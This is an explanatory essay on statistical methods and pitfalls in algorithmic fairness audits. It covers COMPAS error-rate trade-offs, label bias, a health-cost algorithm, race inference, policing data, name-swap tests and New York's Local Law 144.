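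Other critics of ProPublica tested for calibration between groups, which requires people with the same score to reoffend equally often whatever their race. COMPAS roughly passed. This test is stricter than predictive parity in some ways, since it checks all ten scores separately, but Chouldechova points out that a score can pass it and still fail predictive parity. If a larger share of Black than white defendants in the higher-risk category have a 9 or 10, the Black defendants in that category will reoffend more often overall, even if Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend equally often.

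### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova shows that Northpointe generally cannot adjust COMPAS to meet everyone's fairness criteria when the groups have different base rates. The base rates differ in ProPublica's data, where 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants were arrested again.

Her proof is short. Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Out of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly gives a higher rating to pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct higher rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

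FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This is an identity, so it must hold for any score and any group. With the Broward records, it gives:

| Factor | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product (the false positive rate) | 0.448 | 0.235 |

If Northpointe built a new score with the same PPV and FNR for both groups, equal to the averages for all 7,214 defendants (about 61% and 37%), only the base rates would still differ. The false positive rate would then be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones, so different base rates alone could produce most of the gap that ProPublica found.

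Northpointe could instead equalise the false positive rates. If it lowered the Black rate to 23.5% and kept the positive predictive value (PPV) at the white level of 59%, the false negative rate for Black defendants, which is the share of those later rearrested whom COMPAS misses, would rise to around 70%. Using a different cut-off for each race could equalise both error rates but would give up predictive parity. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, which would make (1 − PPV) zero.

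The false positive gap can still be harmful. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy in which everyone with a higher score gets the longer of two penalties. If the penalties are 12 months in jail and no jail time, Black defendants who would not have reoffended spend an average of 5.4 months in jail and white ones 2.8. This difference comes from the false positive rates, and predictive parity does not reduce it. If a higher score brought drug treatment or help finding work instead, the false negative rate might matter more, because white defendants who needed the help would miss out more often.

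Which metric to use therefore depends partly on how courts use the scores, which the audit didn't measure. It counted mistaken scores, not mistaken detentions. A judge may ignore a score, or rely on it more for some defendants than for others. Two people can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the word "biased" applies.

### A mistake that took three years to find

ProPublica published its data, and many researchers used them to test new definitions of fairness. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment and found that the data contained too many people who had reoffended, because the journalists had kept some they should have removed.

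The criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 could have two full years of records. For example, the journalists could follow a defendant assessed in October 2014 for only 18 months. They correctly dropped him if he had no new arrest, because he might still be arrested in the next six months, but they kept him if he had one. Among people assessed after April 1, 2014, they therefore kept 998 with new arrests and none without.

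Removing the 998 lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effects on the disparity metrics are uneven:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The false positive rates can't change, because they include only people with no new arrest, and the mistake didn't add or remove any of them. The false negative rates barely change, because about 62% of the 998 extra people had a higher score, compared with 63% of the other people with a new arrest. In Chouldechova's identity, the fall in the base rate and the fall in the predictive value nearly cancel out.

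The correction weakens Northpointe's argument more than ProPublica's. In the original data, the predictive values differed by about four percentage points. If the true rates were equal, samples of this size would show a gap at least that wide about one time in twenty. In the corrected data the gap is six points, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. "Parity" therefore somewhat overstates the similarity, although the groups may still be close enough for practical purposes, and part of the gap may come from the larger share of Black defendants with very high scores.

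Barenstein notes that Northpointe also missed the mistake when it reanalysed the data. ProPublica described a correct method, saying that the journalists had removed people with less than two years of information. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says the same about another part of the analysis, calling it an "apples to apples comparison". A critic who read only the description would have had no reason to object. Barenstein could find the mistake because he had a row of data for each defendant.

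He did not correct other oddities in the data. For some reason the journalists had dropped the last 756 people in their numbered list, and almost nobody in the data was assessed in June or July 2013. The arrest records came from Florida sources, so a defendant who moved to Georgia and committed a crime there might appear not to have reoffended. Publishing the data lets other people look for such problems, but they can't recover arrests that were missing from the files.

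### Arrests and offences

Even perfect arrest records would show only whom the police arrested. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, and many offenders never get caught. According to FBI statistics cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

If police caught the same share of offenders in every group, comparisons between groups might still be roughly right. But there is good evidence that for some crimes they don't. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, though Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Limited evidence suggests that unequal policing isn't a major factor in arrests for violent crime.

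To work out how much this could matter, Fogliato and colleagues assumed that every Black defendant who reoffended was arrested again, but that some white defendants reoffended without being arrested. They call these white defendants "hidden recidivists". This simplification let them estimate how many more white than Black reoffenders would have to escape arrest before a finding changed.

The finding that COMPAS is calibrated between races is fragile. COMPAS comfortably passes a standard statistical test on the recorded arrests, but 20 hidden white offenders, fewer than 1% of the white defendants, could be enough to make it fail. This is the worst case, because all 20 would need a score of 8, where the recorded gap between the races is already largest. When Fogliato and colleagues limited how many hidden offenders could share one score, 30 were enough. In a related test, if hidden offenders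 made up 7% of white defendants, or about 170 people, COMPAS could fail whatever their scores were.

ProPublica's finding is much harder to overturn. Many people had attributed the gap in error rates to the different base rates, which suggested that the gap might disappear if both groups really offended equally often. We can test this by counting 296 of the white defendants in ProPublica's data as hidden offenders, which raises the white base rate to 51.4%, the same as the Black one. The results depend on those defendants' risk scores.

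| Scores of the 296 hidden white offenders | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low | 29.3% | 60.0% | 59.1% |
| Same mix as white defendants with no new arrest | 23.5% | 54.5% | 67.3% |
| Same mix as white defendants with a new arrest | 16.3% | 47.7% | 77.3% |
| All higher | 4.4% | 36.5% | 93.8% |
| *Black defendants, for comparison* | 44.8% | 28.0% | 63.0% |

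In every row, white defendants still have the lower false positive rate and the higher false negative rate. In the two middle rows, which seem the most realistic, one of the gaps widens and the other stays the same. Fogliato and colleagues also found that equal offending rates would make the disparities larger in most cases. But predictive value stays roughly equal between the groups only if nearly all the hidden offenders had low scores.

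The false positive rates would be equal only if about 710 white defendants, all with low scores, had reoffended without being arrested. More than two-thirds of white defendants would then have reoffended. No number of undetected white reoffenders could make the false negative rates equal. Even if all 349 white defendants with a higher score and no new arrest had reoffended, the white false negative rate would fall only to 35%.

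These calculations leave out wrongful arrests. If police arrested some Black defendants for crimes they hadn't committed, those with higher scores were false positives and the rest were true negatives. Since 72% of Black defendants with a new arrest had higher scores, correcting these labels could easily raise the Black false positive rate further.

Unequal policing probably distorts arrests for violent crime less than other arrests. In ProPublica's results for COMPAS's separate violence score, the false positive rates were 38.1% for Black defendants and 18.5% for white defendants. The ratio is still about two, so drug arrests alone are unlikely to explain the disparity for crime in general.

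Label bias can also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania. The score seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders, because they were rearrested less often than Black offenders with the same score. Of the 31,607 white offenders, 13,552 had a recorded new offence. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being caught, that could explain the whole discrepancy, and police would have missed only 6.9% of white reoffenders. If the state lowered white offenders' scores to match the arrest records, it might be correcting an error that didn't exist and widening the difference in how courts treat the two groups.

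### Health costs and health needs

Auditors of COMPAS have no direct record of offending to compare with arrests, but hospitals record both what patients cost and how ill they are. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses both kinds of record to audit a commercial algorithm that picks patients for extra care. This care includes dedicated nurses and more appointments, so hospitals can offer it only to some patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million Americans a year.

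The algorithm's developers needed a label for "needs extra care" and chose the patient's medical costs in the following year. This was sensible in some ways, because insurers already record costs, sicker patients usually cost more, and one aim of the programme was to save money. The algorithm didn't use race.

The algorithm was close to fair when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found a large gap in patients' health. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

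Both results can be true because the hospital spent about $1,800 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Poorer patients may struggle to get time off work or transport to a clinic, and some Black patients have good reasons to distrust doctors. Because of this spending gap, an accurate prediction of costs underestimates how ill Black patients are, and making it more accurate wouldn't solve the problem.

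The COMPAS dispute was about two ways of counting errors against the same label. Here, the metric stays the same but the label changes, and an auditor with only the insurance claims would have approved the algorithm.

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. They judged each patient's health by the illnesses that patient turned out to have that year, which no hospital could know in advance.

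They also tested a change that a hospital could actually make, which was to train new algorithms on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% ranked by an algorithm trained to predict total costs, and 26.7% of the top 3% ranked by one trained to predict active chronic conditions. Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but left it far below 46.5%.

A hospital that mainly wanted to find its most expensive patients would do worse with the new label. The patients selected by the cost algorithm accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those selected by the algorithm trained on chronic conditions. Leaving the choice to doctors made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. It was 19.2%, compared with the 18.3% that the hospital would have got by picking at random among patients with similar scores.

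The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy label, because the audit took it from diagnoses in the hospital's records, and patients who don't come in can't be diagnosed. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.31 a year on average compared with 4.94, though they made more emergency visits. If doctors missed a larger share of Black patients' illnesses, the audit understated the gap. For example, if doctors recorded 90% of white patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients', the true averages at the cut-off would be about 4.2 and 6.0, and Black patients would have 42% more conditions than white patients, instead of the recorded 26%.

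Recording errors could explain the gap only if doctors missed a larger share of white patients' conditions than of Black patients'. If doctors recorded every condition that Black patients had, they would need to miss about 21% of white patients' conditions for the two groups to be equally ill. That is hard to believe, because white patients saw doctors more often outside emergencies. Obermeyer and colleagues also checked test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which depend less on a doctor's judgement. Black patients had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than white patients with the same score. Hospitals have these results only for patients who took the tests, but the results make it much less likely that the gap comes from how doctors record diagnoses.

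A count of conditions may still be a poor guide to who should get the extra care. It treats mild arthritis and heart failure as one condition each. Using it to assign places also assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, when some may be too ill for extra appointments to help and others may already have excellent care. A hospital could learn more about who benefits by offering places to some eligible patients at random and comparing how they fared with those who were not offered one. Without such a comparison, auditors can show that the algorithm passed over sicker Black patients in favour of healthier white ones, but not how much better off those patients would have been in the programme.

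## Groups, missing cases and comparisons in a fairness audit

ProPublica's journalists had records on thousands of defendants and knew each one's race. Many auditors have records on only a few hundred people and must guess their race from names and addresses. They may also know nothing about the people an employer rejected or a police officer ignored.

### A hundred applicants per group

The invented hiring tool selected 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B. For these 200 people, the gap in selection rates is exactly 10 percentage points. But an auditor usually wants to know how the tool treats applicants in general, and another 200 people would have given somewhat different figures.

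The *standard error* measures how much the gap would typically vary between samples. Here it is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.061,

or about 6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, so it runs from about −2 to 22 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap about 95% of the time. For the ratio of the selection rates, the interval runs from 0.41 to 1.09, so group B's true rate could plausibly be less than half of group A's or slightly higher than it.

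American regulators have long treated a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths as a warning sign. With 100 applicants per group, a tool that picked a quarter of all applicants at random would produce a ratio below four-fifths about a third of the time. If 1,000 people from each group had applied and each group's selection rate had stayed the same, the interval for the gap would narrow to between 6 and 14 percentage points.

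Samples quickly become small when auditors look at smaller groups. If 20 of group B's applicants are women over 50 and the tool selects four of them, their true selection rate could be from about 8% to 42%. An auditor who checks 20 such subgroups should also expect one of them to fail a 5% significance test by chance. Nor does a confidence interval account for an unrepresentative sample. If all 200 people applied for warehouse jobs, the auditor has learned very little about how the tool treats accountants.

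### Guessing who belongs to which group

American credit card companies and car lenders have to show that they don't discriminate by race, but they generally may not ask applicants their race. Regulators have therefore inferred race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures for a person's surname and neighbourhood.

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. Of the people with a certain surname, 60% belong to group B, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In a certain neighbourhood, 80% of people belong to group B, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 6 to 1, so someone with that surname who lives in that neighbourhood has about an 86% chance of belonging to group B. This assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. The estimate would be wrong if the group B families with that surname mostly lived in another part of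 town.

The method helped support a $98 million fine against a car lender, though researchers had found that it seemed to exaggerate disparities. Random labelling mistakes should make disparities look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 40% of group A and 20% of group B, the groups are the same size, and 20% of the labels in each are wrong at random. The people labelled A are then 80% A and 20% B, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%. The rate for people labelled B is 24%, so the true gap of 20 points appears as 12. An auditor who knows the error rate can recover the true gap by dividing 12 by 0.6, though this also widens her confidence interval by two-thirds.

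*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how the mistakes can instead make a gap look larger. In its first example, 70 people from group A and 30 from group B live in a rich neighbourhood, and the numbers are reversed in a poor one. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B. An auditor who labels everyone by the majority group in their neighbourhood finds approval rates of 100% for group A and 0% for group B, because the people she mislabels are the 30 group B members who got loans and the 30 group A members who didn't.

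In Chen and colleagues' second example, the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of group B and 70% of group A in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of group B and 20% of group A in the poor one. Chen and colleagues also propose a weighted method, which counts each person in the rich neighbourhood as 70% of a group A member and 30% of a group B member. The last row of this table reverses the second example, so that the lender favours group A.

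| Lending policy | True gap | Gap using majority labels | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours group B in each neighbourhood | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favours group A in each neighbourhood | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

The weighted method measures the gap exactly if the lender treats neighbours equally, but understates it if the lender treats members of group B worse than their neighbours, which is the kind of discrimination many auditors are looking for.

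Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which applicants had reported their race. They guessed race from location alone, because the public data omit surnames. Labelling people by their most likely race overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Labelling only people whose race they could guess with over 90% probability excluded 63% of applicants and overstated the gaps even more. An auditor without the true labels could report both estimates as a rough range, but she would have to assume that the errors in her estimates resemble those in the mortgage data.

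### People who never enter the records

*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) points out that an employer finds out how well candidates perform only if it hires them. Lenders don't learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid, and police can't rearrest a defendant a judge has kept in jail. Police records usually cover the people officers stopped but not the people they saw but didn't stop.

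In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force*, the economist Roland Fryer found that Black and Hispanic people were over 50% more likely to experience some force when they dealt with police. Adjusting for context and for the civilians' behaviour reduced this gap but didn't remove it. He found no racial difference in police shootings.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that analyses of this kind understate discrimination if officers are more willing to stop Black people. For example, officers might see equal numbers of Black and white people behaving in the same ways. They might stop everyone who does something serious, but stop people for minor things only if they are Black. They might then use force in 30% of serious stops and 10% of minor ones.

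| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Serious stops | 100 | 100 |
| Minor stops | 0 | 100 |
| Uses of force | 30 | 40 |
| Force per 100 stops | 30 | 20 |

Officers used force on ten Black people whom they would have left alone if those people had been white, even though the last row makes officers look rougher with white people. Separating serious from minor stops wouldn't reveal this difference in treatment, because officers used force equally often on both groups in serious stops, and there are no minor stops of white people for comparison.

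Knox and colleagues correct for the missing people by estimating what share of stops of Black people were discriminatory, meaning officers would not have stopped a white person in the same situation. They multiply this share by the rate of force against white people and add the result to the raw gap. In the example, half the stops of Black people were discriminatory, so the corrected gap is −10 + 0.5 × 30 = 5 uses of force per 100 stops. Over 200 stops, that comes to the ten people.

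Knox and colleagues applied this to about 5 million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013. Nobody knows what share of those stops were discriminatory, so they took estimates from earlier research. One study implied 32%. In another, 3.8% of stops of white people and 2.5% of stops of Black people produced evidence of the suspected crime. If the non-discriminatory stops of Black people produced evidence 3.8% of the time and the discriminatory ones never did, the discriminatory share would be 1 − 2.5/3.8, or 34%. It would be higher if discriminatory stops sometimes produced evidence.

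New York police used force against Black and Hispanic people about 780,000 times in that period. By Fryer's approach, about 10% of those incidents would not have happened if the person had been white. Correcting for discriminatory stops, using the 32% estimate and a similar one for Hispanic people, raised the figure to 39%. The correction is proportional to the share of discriminatory stops, so if only one stop in ten was discriminatory, the 39% would fall to about 19%.

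Knox and colleagues also assume that, after they adjust for factors such as precinct and time of day, officers encounter white people and minorities in equally suspicious circumstances. They acknowledge that nobody can test this without data on people whom officers didn't stop. But leaving out the correction amounts to assuming that no stops were discriminatory, which is harder to believe. Fryer had recognised the difficulty, and Knox and colleagues quote him as writing that solving it was "outside the scope of this paper".

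Other mistakes in this dispute were easier to settle. Knox and colleagues found that when Fryer studied serious force, he had dropped every stop in which officers used only milder force. For batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8% of all uses of force from the data. Knox and colleagues also corrected mistakes of their own. In an *Erratum* (2020) they reduced one comparison from eleven times to nine, and in a *Corrigendum* (2026) they reported that a coding error had set the discriminatory share to 35% instead of 32% in some estimates for Black people. They say their conclusions and most of the numbers change little.

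### Equal hit rates and unequal standards

Researchers often compare how often people in each group get a loan or a job, after adjusting for relevant differences such as income. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) notes that these researchers generally assume they have data on everything relevant. The economist Gary Becker suggested comparing the results of the decisions instead. If police find drugs less often in searches of Black drivers than in searches of white drivers, they may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

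The *hit rate* is the share of searches that find something. Equal hit rates can hide unequal standards. Suppose officers search white drivers only if they have at least a 30% chance of carrying drugs, but search Black drivers if they have at least a 10% chance. All the white drivers they search have a 40% chance. Half of the Black drivers they search have a 20% chance, and the other half have a 60% chance. The hit rate is 40% for both groups, even though officers would not have searched a white driver with a 20% chance.

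Hit rates can also differ when officers apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose officers search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If half of the white drivers they search have a 20% chance and half have a 60% chance, the hit rate is 40%. If three-quarters of the Black drivers they search have a 20% chance and the rest have a 60% chance, the hit rate is 30%. A researcher who looked only at hit rates would wrongly conclude that the officers used a lower standard for Black drivers.

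Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. A hit rate averages over everyone the officers searched, but a difference in standards affects only borderline cases. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed a "threshold test" that estimates the officers' standards and the drivers' risks together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing hit rates can mislead in practice as well as in theory. The test must assume a general shape for the distribution of risk, since nobody can observe the chance that an individual driver is carrying drugs.

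The same problem affects the 34% that Knox and colleagues calculated from hit rates. If the white people New York police stopped were more often carrying something obvious, such as a visible weapon, the hit rates could differ even if officers applied one standard. The study behind the 34% adjusted for many details officers could see before each stop, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

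### Changing only the name

An experimenter can choose what differs between the people she compares. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with pairs of invented résumés that differed only in the name. Résumés with white-sounding names, such as Emily and Greg, got 50% more interview invitations than those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Narayanan (2022) says in *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination* that this gap was as large as the effect of eight more years of experience.

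An auditor can run the same experiment on a language model that scores résumés. She can submit 10,000 résumés twice each, changing only the name, at little cost and without wasting any employer's time. Because the two copies of each résumé differ only in the name, differences in qualifications can't produce a gap in scores, and with so many pairs sampling error should be small.

The auditor still has to assume that the names differ only in the race they suggest. Suppose the model gives an average score of 60 with names common in rich white families, 55 with names common in poor white families, and 55 with names common in poor Black families. If she compared only the first and third sets, she would report a racial gap of five points, although the model was responding to class. She can test for this by using many names and matching them for class. Some people would object that an employer who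 assumes Black applicants are poor is also discriminating by race, so matching the names removes part of what she wanted to measure.

Name-swapping can also miss discrimination. Suppose a model ignores names but takes 10 points off anyone who lives in certain postcodes. If 60% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live there, Black applicants lose an average of 6 points and white applicants lose 2, a gap of 4 points. A name-swapping audit would find no gap because both résumés in each pair have the same address. Narayanan says the original experiment "drastically underestimates discrimination" for this reason.

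Even a well-designed audit of this kind applies only to the model and instructions the auditor tested. If the auditor asked the model to score applicants out of 100, but the employer tells it to reject nine in ten, a small difference in scores could matter much more or not at all.

### Running the audit every way

When several choices seem reasonable, an auditor can try all of them. Psychologists developed this approach, called *multiverse analysis*, after many published results in their field failed to replicate. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapts it to fairness audits. The paper uses US census data to build models that predict which people on low incomes have public health insurance.

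They listed nine decisions that a developer might make without much thought, such as whether to leave race out of the data, how to group people's ages, and where to set the cut-off for a positive prediction. Each had two to five options, which gave 61,440 combinations.

They also listed three decisions the auditor makes. She can compare white people with all minorities combined or keep each minority separate, include or exclude small groups, and use one of seven selections of people, such as everyone or only residents of Los Angeles. That gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to audit a single model. They measured disparity as the larger of two gaps between racial groups, the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. This measure is 0 for a perfectly equal model and 1 for a completely unequal one.

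Simson and colleagues found that the same model could get vastly different scores depending on the choice of audit. This can happen when an auditor combines minority groups. Suppose a model produces false positives for 20% of white people, 15% of 300 Asian people and 35% of 100 Black people. That is 45 false positives for Asian people and 35 for Black people, so the combined minority rate is 80 out of 400, or 20%. This matches the white rate, so the gap is zero. If the auditor keeps the groups separate, the largest gap is 20 percentage points, between Black and Asian people.

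A company could run all 28 audits and publish only the best result. Simson and colleagues call this fairness hacking, and publishing all 28 would prevent it. A reader could then see whether the disparity appears in nearly every version or only among residents of Los Angeles. But the 28 results aren't independent samples, and finding a disparity in 25 of them doesn't mean there is an 89% chance that the model is unfair. The auditor also chose which options to list, so she could make a disparity look fragile by adding ten unreasonable ones.

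### Audits under New York's law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it is the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people, and covers disparities by race and gender only.

Few audits appeared at first. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found only five companies' results after asking lawyers and auditors and searching online. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit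 of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department handled complaints inconsistently and checked the bias audits poorly. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to the same article.

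A researcher who averaged the published ratios would also be missing cases, because the companies with the worst results have the most reason not to publish. An employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law, or it may not use a tool the law covers.

A good selection-rate ratio doesn't show that a tool works. A program that picked applicants at random would select from every group at about the same rate and, given enough applicants, would pass. Narayanan describes software that is supposed to predict job performance from a 30-second video, and an experiment in which putting a bookshelf behind the applicant substantially changed the scores. He calls such tools "elaborate random number generators" and complains that regulators mostly ask whether they select fewer Black applicants than white ones.

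### Narayanan against his own field

Narayanan thought ProPublica's audit was wonderful when it came out in 2016. Six years later, he told an audience at Princeton that quantitative research on discrimination, as currently practised, does more harm than good. He estimated that a typical paper involves at least 10 to 20 subjective choices that could substantially change its conclusions. With only two options per choice, there would be about a thousand to a million possible versions of the paper. So when he complained that extinction forecasts look more precise than they are, he had already made the same complaint about his own field.

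Narayanan also argued that researchers can miss discrimination that happens in small steps. About 7% of the staff of America's largest companies are Black, but only 1% of the chief executives are. He imagined that an employee needs 20 years of good quarterly reviews to reach the top, and that managers rate white employees 2.5% higher for the same work. Over 80 reviews, the advantage compounds to a factor of 1.025^80, or about 7, which is enough to explain the whole disparity. He estimated that a researcher would need tens of thousands of reviews to detect a bias that small.

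Narayanan's calculation also depends on a subjective choice, which is to multiply the advantages from each review. If they add up instead, 80 reviews make white employees only three times as likely to reach the top, and managers would need a bias of 7.5% to produce a sevenfold difference. The bias may also be detectable, since a company with 10,000 employees produces 40,000 quarterly reviews a year. Many of them concern the same people, so they contain less information than 40,000 independent reviews. But the larger obstacle is probably that outsiders can't get the data, and Narayanan complains that the organisations under suspicion usually produce it.

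Narayanan also criticises the habit of explaining disparities away. In one study, women driving for Uber earned 7% less per hour than men. The researchers attributed this to where women drove, their shorter experience and their slower driving, and concluded that discrimination wasn't the cause. Narayanan points out that some women may avoid certain areas because they are unsafe, and that some may have less experience because they quit after being harassed. Women were 2.7 times as likely as men to leave the platform, which the paper mentioned only in passing. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives a similar example about lenders who refuse loans in minority neighbourhoods. A researcher who compares only applicants from the same neighbourhood will find no discrimination, because the lenders discriminate by neighbourhood.

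Researchers normally assume there is no discrimination until the data show otherwise. Narayanan suggests they could sometimes presume instead that a disparity like the one among chief executives comes from discrimination, and ask anyone who disagrees to prove it. On AI extinction, he and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the people who are worried. These positions are compatible if there is much more independent evidence of racial discrimination than of machines that can kill everyone, and Narayanan does cite independent evidence of discrimination. But a presumption based on other evidence is a judgement about what is likely, and he hasn't given a probability.

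American courts divide the burden of proof between the employee and the employer. The employee first shows a disparity, and the employer then has to give a business reason for it. The employee can still win by showing that the employer could have met its goals in a less discriminatory way. Narayanan admires this approach and thinks researchers could learn from it.

He wants researchers to keep using quantitative methods. He says almost none of the problems he lists are inherent to them, and he recommends collecting better data and describing it plainly before trying to work out causes.

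### From counting to modelling

The best reply to Narayanan's criticisms is that auditors can state their assumptions, vary them and often test them. Chen and colleagues checked guesses about race against what 17 million applicants had reported. An auditor who suspects that the names she uses signal class can add more names. Knox and colleagues suggest recording every car that passes a traffic camera and matching the number plates to police records, so that researchers can compare drivers the police stopped with drivers they didn't.

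Some assumptions still can't be tested. Even with the cameras, nobody could tell whether police would have stopped a particular Black driver if he had been white. The table ranks audit claims from those that need little more than counting to those that depend heavily on a model.

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The tool selected 30 of these 100 applicants and 20 of those 100 | Accurate records |
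| The tool would select future applicants from the two groups at different rates | Future applicants resembling these ones |
| A language model scores the same résumé lower when the name sounds Black | What else the names suggest, and the instructions to the model |
| A risk score wrongly labels more Black than white defendants as higher risk | Arrests as a proxy label, and a cut-off |
| A lender approves fewer Black than white applicants, when the auditor has guessed their race | How the wrong guesses relate to who gets a loan |
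| Police search Black drivers on weaker evidence | The unseen distribution of risk among drivers |
| 39% of police force against Black and Hispanic people was discriminatory | The share of discriminatory stops, and encounters that nobody recorded |

The order can change with the data. If a lender's customers volunteered their race, its approval rates would move up to the second row. A risk score's error rates might belong in a lower row for drug offences than for violent crime, because arrests are a poor guide to who commits drug offences. The claims near the top are the easiest to check but the least informative about discrimination. For example, a reader can confirm the 30 and the 20 without learning whether the tool rejected anyone because of their race.
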